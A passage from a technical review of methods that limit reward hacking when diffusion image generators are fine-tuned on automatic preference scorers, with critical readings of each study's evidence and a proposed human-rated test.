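He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. The run with a plain penalty also did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
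|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| Plain penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of the unpenalized run and avoided most of that run's losses on other metrics. But GARDO used ImageReward to help choose which images to penalize, so its ImageReward result is not independent. Its diversity result isn't either, because DINOv3 was used to compute both the diversity bonus and the diversity measurement. On PickScore and HPSv3, which were not used in training, GARDO scored slightly below the base model, while the plain penalty scored slightly above it but had a much lower GenEval score. Liu and colleagues' penalized runs eventually reached the same reward as their unpenalized ones, so GARDO's main advantage may be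 speed. He and colleagues did not ask people to compare the images.

### A clipping rule that never took effect

Flow-GRPO's clipping rule is also meant to prevent excessive updates. But *GRPO-Guard* reports that the ratio of new to old probability never reached the rule's upper limit during training, so the rule did not restrain updates towards high-scoring images. It did restrain updates away from low-scoring images, mostly at the last step.

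A likely explanation is that the steps are Gaussian. If an update shifts the centre of a step by d standard deviations, in a direction unrelated to the noise drawn at that step, the logarithm of the ratio has an average of −d²/2 and a standard deviation of d. At d = 4, these are −8 and 4, so the ratio exceeds 1 only about 2% of the time. *GRPO-Guard* corrects this bias, so that the rule limits both kinds of update about equally at every step.

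Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of two training tasks, GenEval and text rendering. They clearly favoured the corrected method for image quality and overall. But they compared it only with methods that had no KL penalty, and not with the base model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the corrected method also used a third of the original learning rate, so some of the improvement may come from the model changing more slowly during training.

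### Several scorers at once

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors they do not share. In the earlier example with normal errors, replacing one scorer with the average of four whose errors are independent cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The share of the measured gain that is a gain in human value then rises from 50% to 80%. If the four scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.625 and the share rises to 62%. At that correlation, the share cannot exceed 67%, however many scorers are averaged.

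A practical test in *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave worse results than this calculation suggests. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Gemini 3 Flash then compared its images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts from Arena's users, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the fine-tuned model 38.2% of the time, and a version trained on PickScore alone 52.2% of the time. When they fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev instead, the figures were 51.0% and 60.8%. Ban and colleagues conclude that combining the scorers amplified a bias towards appearance that all four share.

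### The minimum-norm combination in MARBLE

A weighted sum can also improve one score at the expense of another. In training on five rewards, Zhao and colleagues found that the weighted-sum update pointed against at least one reward's own gradient in 80% of batches. *MARBLE* instead computes a gradient for each reward, scales each to length 1 to give ĝ₁ to ĝ₅, and finds the weights that solve

minimize ‖α₁ĝ₁ + … + α₅ĝ₅‖², with every α ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α₅ = 1

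The solution is the shortest such mixture, and it never points against any of the gradients in it. Suppose the gradient for reward A is (3, 0) and the gradient for reward B is (−0.5, 0.87). Their sum is (2.5, 0.87), which has an inner product of −0.5 with B's gradient, so a small step in that direction raises A and lowers B. If A's gradient is scaled down to (1, 0), the shortest mixture lies halfway between the two gradients, at (0.25, 0.43). Its inner product with each scaled gradient is 0.25, so a small step raises both rewards. If the gradients pointed in opposite directions, the shortest mixture would be zero, because no small step could raise both rewards.

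The method also keeps similar scorers from counting twice. If two scorers have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1), their plain average is (0.67, 0.33), while the shortest mixture is (0.5, 0.5).

Computing five gradients at every step is slow, so *MARBLE* updates the weights only every ten steps and smooths them over time. Between updates, it applies them to the unscaled gradients in a single pass, which runs at 97% of the speed of a weighted sum. With this shortcut, the guarantee no longer holds. In the example, equal weights on the unscaled gradients give (1.25, 0.43), which lowers B again. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that *MARBLE*'s update was aligned with every reward in all the batches they measured. Solving for the weights at every step gave a lower HPSv2.1 score (0.301 instead of 0.355), which they attribute to noise in the weights.

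The guarantee applies only to the reward scores. A training step that raises all five rewards can also increase any error they share, and *MARBLE*'s small human study did not compare the fine-tuned model with the base model.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame reward hacking partly on using the same target score for all prompts. The highest score a good image can reach varies between prompts, so a common target pushes the model too far on some of them.

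One method generates 50 images per prompt before training and rates each with several scorers. It keeps an image unless another image for that prompt scores higher on at least one scorer and no lower on the rest. Training then moves the model's weaker images towards the scores of the kept ones, so the first targets are scores that the base model has already reached for the same prompt.

GPT-4o is used to check for early signs of collapse at fixed intervals. When it finds them, the method drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model being trained, which amounts to early stopping for one scorer at a time. The method then uses the remaining scorers to set new targets from the best images the model produces during training. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples.

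Ten annotators preferred the fine-tuned model to the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76.3% of comparisons, and to six other fine-tuned versions in 61% to 80%. Ba and colleagues report using 300 prompts, but all seven percentages equal whole numbers of wins out of 93, so each may be based on only 93 comparisons. Even with 93 comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate over the base model is 68% to 85%. PickScore, a held-out scorer, rose by only 0.07, which predicts a win rate of 52%, so it greatly understated the gain here.

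### Smoothing the scorer

When a method passes the scorer's gradient back to the generator, training can also raise an image's score sharply through tiny changes, perhaps too small to see. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim compare this to adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly to make a classifier mislabel it.

They replace an image's score with the lowest score among all images within a small distance ρ. One step against the gradient finds this approximately:

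smoothed score ≈ r(x − ρ·∇r / ‖∇r‖) ≈ r(x) − ρ·‖∇r‖

Suppose two images both score 23, but the lowest score among slightly altered versions is 22.9 for the first and 21 for the second. Training on the smoothed score favours the first because its score depends less on exact pixel values. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, evaluating each update at the nearby weights that lower the score most.

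In one run with HPSv2 as the reward, the generated images' PickScore and ImageReward fell as the scorer became steeper around them (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). This fits the theory, but any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated.

Smoothing cannot correct a broad error. In the saturation example, the scorer's slope is the same everywhere, so subtracting ρ·‖∇r‖ lowers all scores equally and leaves training unchanged. For the same reason, smoothing would not correct a scorer that gradually favours vivid colours over a wide range.

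Seventeen people compared images from two gradient-based methods, ReFL and DRTune, with and without smoothing. The smoothed versions won 57% to 68% of the comparisons, depending on the method, the base model and the question. Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions, and it did not include images from the base models. For Stable Diffusion 3, both smoothed versions had a PickScore of 22.41 on HPSv2's test prompts, almost the same as the base model's 22.40.

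### A scorer for newer generators and later stages

A better scorer would address the cause of the gap between measured gains and human judgement. *HPSv3++* extends HPSv3 to newer generators and to images made during fine-tuning. Qwen-Image made six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators picked the best and worst of each six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for how they looked. Fine-tuning needs comparisons like these between images from the same model.

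The first stage of training uses these labels. To preserve what the scorer learned from HPDv3, the procedure compares the gradients from the old and new data. If they conflict, it removes the part of the new gradient that opposes the old one.

The second stage adds unlabelled images from generators of different ability and from six points in the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX. The scorer learns to spread its scores for similar images further apart. It also takes as input how far fine-tuning has progressed, and widens the spread as training proceeds. A wider spread alone doesn't improve the training signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the widening.

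| Test set | HPSv3 | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| Qwen-Image pairs, appearance | 74.5% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-Image pairs, prompt | 73.3% | 79.8% | 88.1% |

The whole gain on HPDv3 came from the second stage, which also trains the scorer to rank images from different generators. The scorer may therefore have learned to recognize the stronger generator, which would help on HPDv3 but not in fine-tuning, where all the images come from one model. Recognition is not the whole explanation, because the scorer also improved on the Qwen-Image pairs. But these pairs are easy, since each contains the best and worst of six images, and the developers had discarded labels that conflicted with both HPSv3 and a judge model.

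Twelve people also compared images for 100 prompts from two versions of Qwen-Image, one fine-tuned on HPSv3 and the other on HPSv3++. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. Even if all the votes on each prompt were identical, leaving only 100 independent results, the confidence interval would be 69% to 86%, so fine-tuning on HPSv3++ very probably produces a better model than fine-tuning on HPSv3. The study does not establish that either version beats the original Qwen-Image. The automatic results don't settle this because the published table gives Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL identical starting values on three metrics, probably through a copying error.

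### Linked questions instead of one score

Ban and colleagues replace the single score with a checklist. Like the question-based metrics described earlier, it breaks the prompt into yes/no questions, and it records which ones depend on others. For a red cat sitting on a blue chair, the questions are:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
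5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

If there is no cat, questions 2 and 5 automatically count as failed, and an image with only a blue chair scores 2 out of 5. Without these links between questions, the vision-language model that answers them might mark question 2 as passed because of a red cushion. Training without the links produced a slightly worse generator, which won 45.8% of Gemini-judged comparisons against the one trained with the full method.

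Qwen3.5-27B, the model that answers questions during training, gave the same answer as a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions about 100 images. Always answering yes would have matched the annotator on 70% of them.

The checklist does not measure beauty, so Ban and colleagues added PickScore and normalized each reward within its group before combining them. On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on the combination raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

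They then collected 1,899 human votes on versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the sides randomized and Gemini's verdicts hidden. Every comparison included the model trained on the checklist and PickScore. The last column gives Bradley–Terry estimates of how each opponent would do against the base model.

| Opponent | Human win rate of checklist and PickScore | Implied win rate of opponent over base |
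|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.9% | – |
| Trained on PickScore | 56.2% | 50% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 63.0% | 43% |
| Trained on selected images | 64.9% | 41% |
| Trained on four scorers | 70.2% | 35% |
| Trained on ImageReward | 95.5% | 6% |

These votes are no evidence that people preferred any version trained on preference scorers alone to the original model. The checklist version, however, narrowly beat the original. With about 300 votes, the interval around 55.9% runs from 50% to 62%.

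The paper's benchmark, also called *Arena-T2I Hard*, has 310 long, difficult prompts, averaging about 30 questions each. The checklist version raised the base model's score on it from 0.328 to 0.405. This is weaker evidence than the votes, because the benchmark and the reward use the same kind of checklist. Ban and colleagues themselves criticize papers that report progress only on metrics similar to the training reward.

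### New human labels during training

All these remedies rely on human choices made before fine-tuning, which changes the images the model produces. A more direct remedy is to ask people to compare images from the fine-tuned model and retrain the scorer on their answers. In the saturation example, the old labels contain little evidence that people dislike very strong colours. After training at β = 0.25, the average saturation is 4, and people would usually choose the less saturated of two images. New labels would therefore reveal the scorer's error on the images the model now produces.

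The main drawback is the time people spend labelling. At 20 seconds per comparison, 10,000 pairs with three votes each take about 170 hours, and fine-tuning has to wait for the results. Further fine-tuning changes the model's outputs again, so the process has to be repeated several times. The scorer must also keep training on the old labels, or it may become less accurate on ordinary images.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and language-model chatbots about once a week with new human comparisons. Hugo Touvron and colleagues (2023) also collected labels weekly for *Llama 2*, because their reward model became less accurate as the chatbot's answers changed.

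In *HPSv3++*, people labelled images from a recent generator, but not the paper's images from successive stages of fine-tuning, which are where a scorer most needs correction.

New labels can't remove a bias the labellers share, such as a preference for attractive faces, and comparisons of single images would still not reveal a loss of variety.

### When other scorers stand in for people

Many papers claim to reduce reward hacking on the evidence that a "gold" score rises or stops falling. Gao and colleagues could treat their gold model as the truth because it had produced the training labels, but in image research the gold score usually comes from other scorers with errors of their own. *GRPO-Guard* combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into its gold score. Kim and Sim use PickScore and ImageReward in place of human preference.

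Checking a remedy with other scorers is circular if they share errors with the training scorer. For example, a remedy could stop the model from exploiting errors that only the training scorer makes, and the model could then exploit the shared errors instead.

| Change during training | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human value | +1 | +1 |
| Error shared by all scorers | +1 | +2 |
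| Error of the training scorer alone | +2 | 0 |
| Training score | +4 | +3 |
| Gold score | +2 | +3 |

The training score and the gold score now agree perfectly, and the remedy seems to have ended the reward hacking, but people don't like the images any more or less than before.

Gold scores can still give a useful warning. HPSv3 fell sharply in the unpenalized run by He and colleagues, which is a good reason to look at the images. A gold score can also be right. Human votes were needed to establish this in the study by Ban and colleagues, where they favoured the same model as Gemini in every comparison.

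### A test that does not depend on scorers

A direct test of a remedy would need four models: the base model at its usual guidance scale, the base model at a tuned guidance scale, an ordinary fine-tuned model with a KL penalty, and a model fine-tuned with the remedy. It could run as follows:

1. Before training, collect 800 new prompts from real users and assign a random seed to each. Remove any that resemble the training prompts.
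2. Save both fine-tuned models at regular intervals, and choose versions with the same training score. At the same number of steps, a remedy could look better only because it learns more slowly.
3. Generate images from the base model at several guidance scales on separate prompts. Keep the scale that brings its training score closest to that of the fine-tuned models.
4. Generate one image per prompt from each model with the assigned seed, and discard none.
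5. Show raters from outside the project the remedy's image beside each of the other three, with names hidden and sides randomized. Ask which they prefer overall, and count ties as half a win.
6. For 100 of the prompts, also show sets of eight images and ask about variety in a named attribute.

Eight hundred prompts are enough to detect a win rate of about 55%. If the remedy beats ordinary fine-tuning but not the base model, it has only limited the damage from fine-tuning. If it beats the base model at the usual guidance scale but not at the tuned one, users could get the same benefit by adjusting the guidance scale. The three comparisons produce 2,400 pairs, and collecting one vote on each takes 20 hours at 30 seconds per vote.
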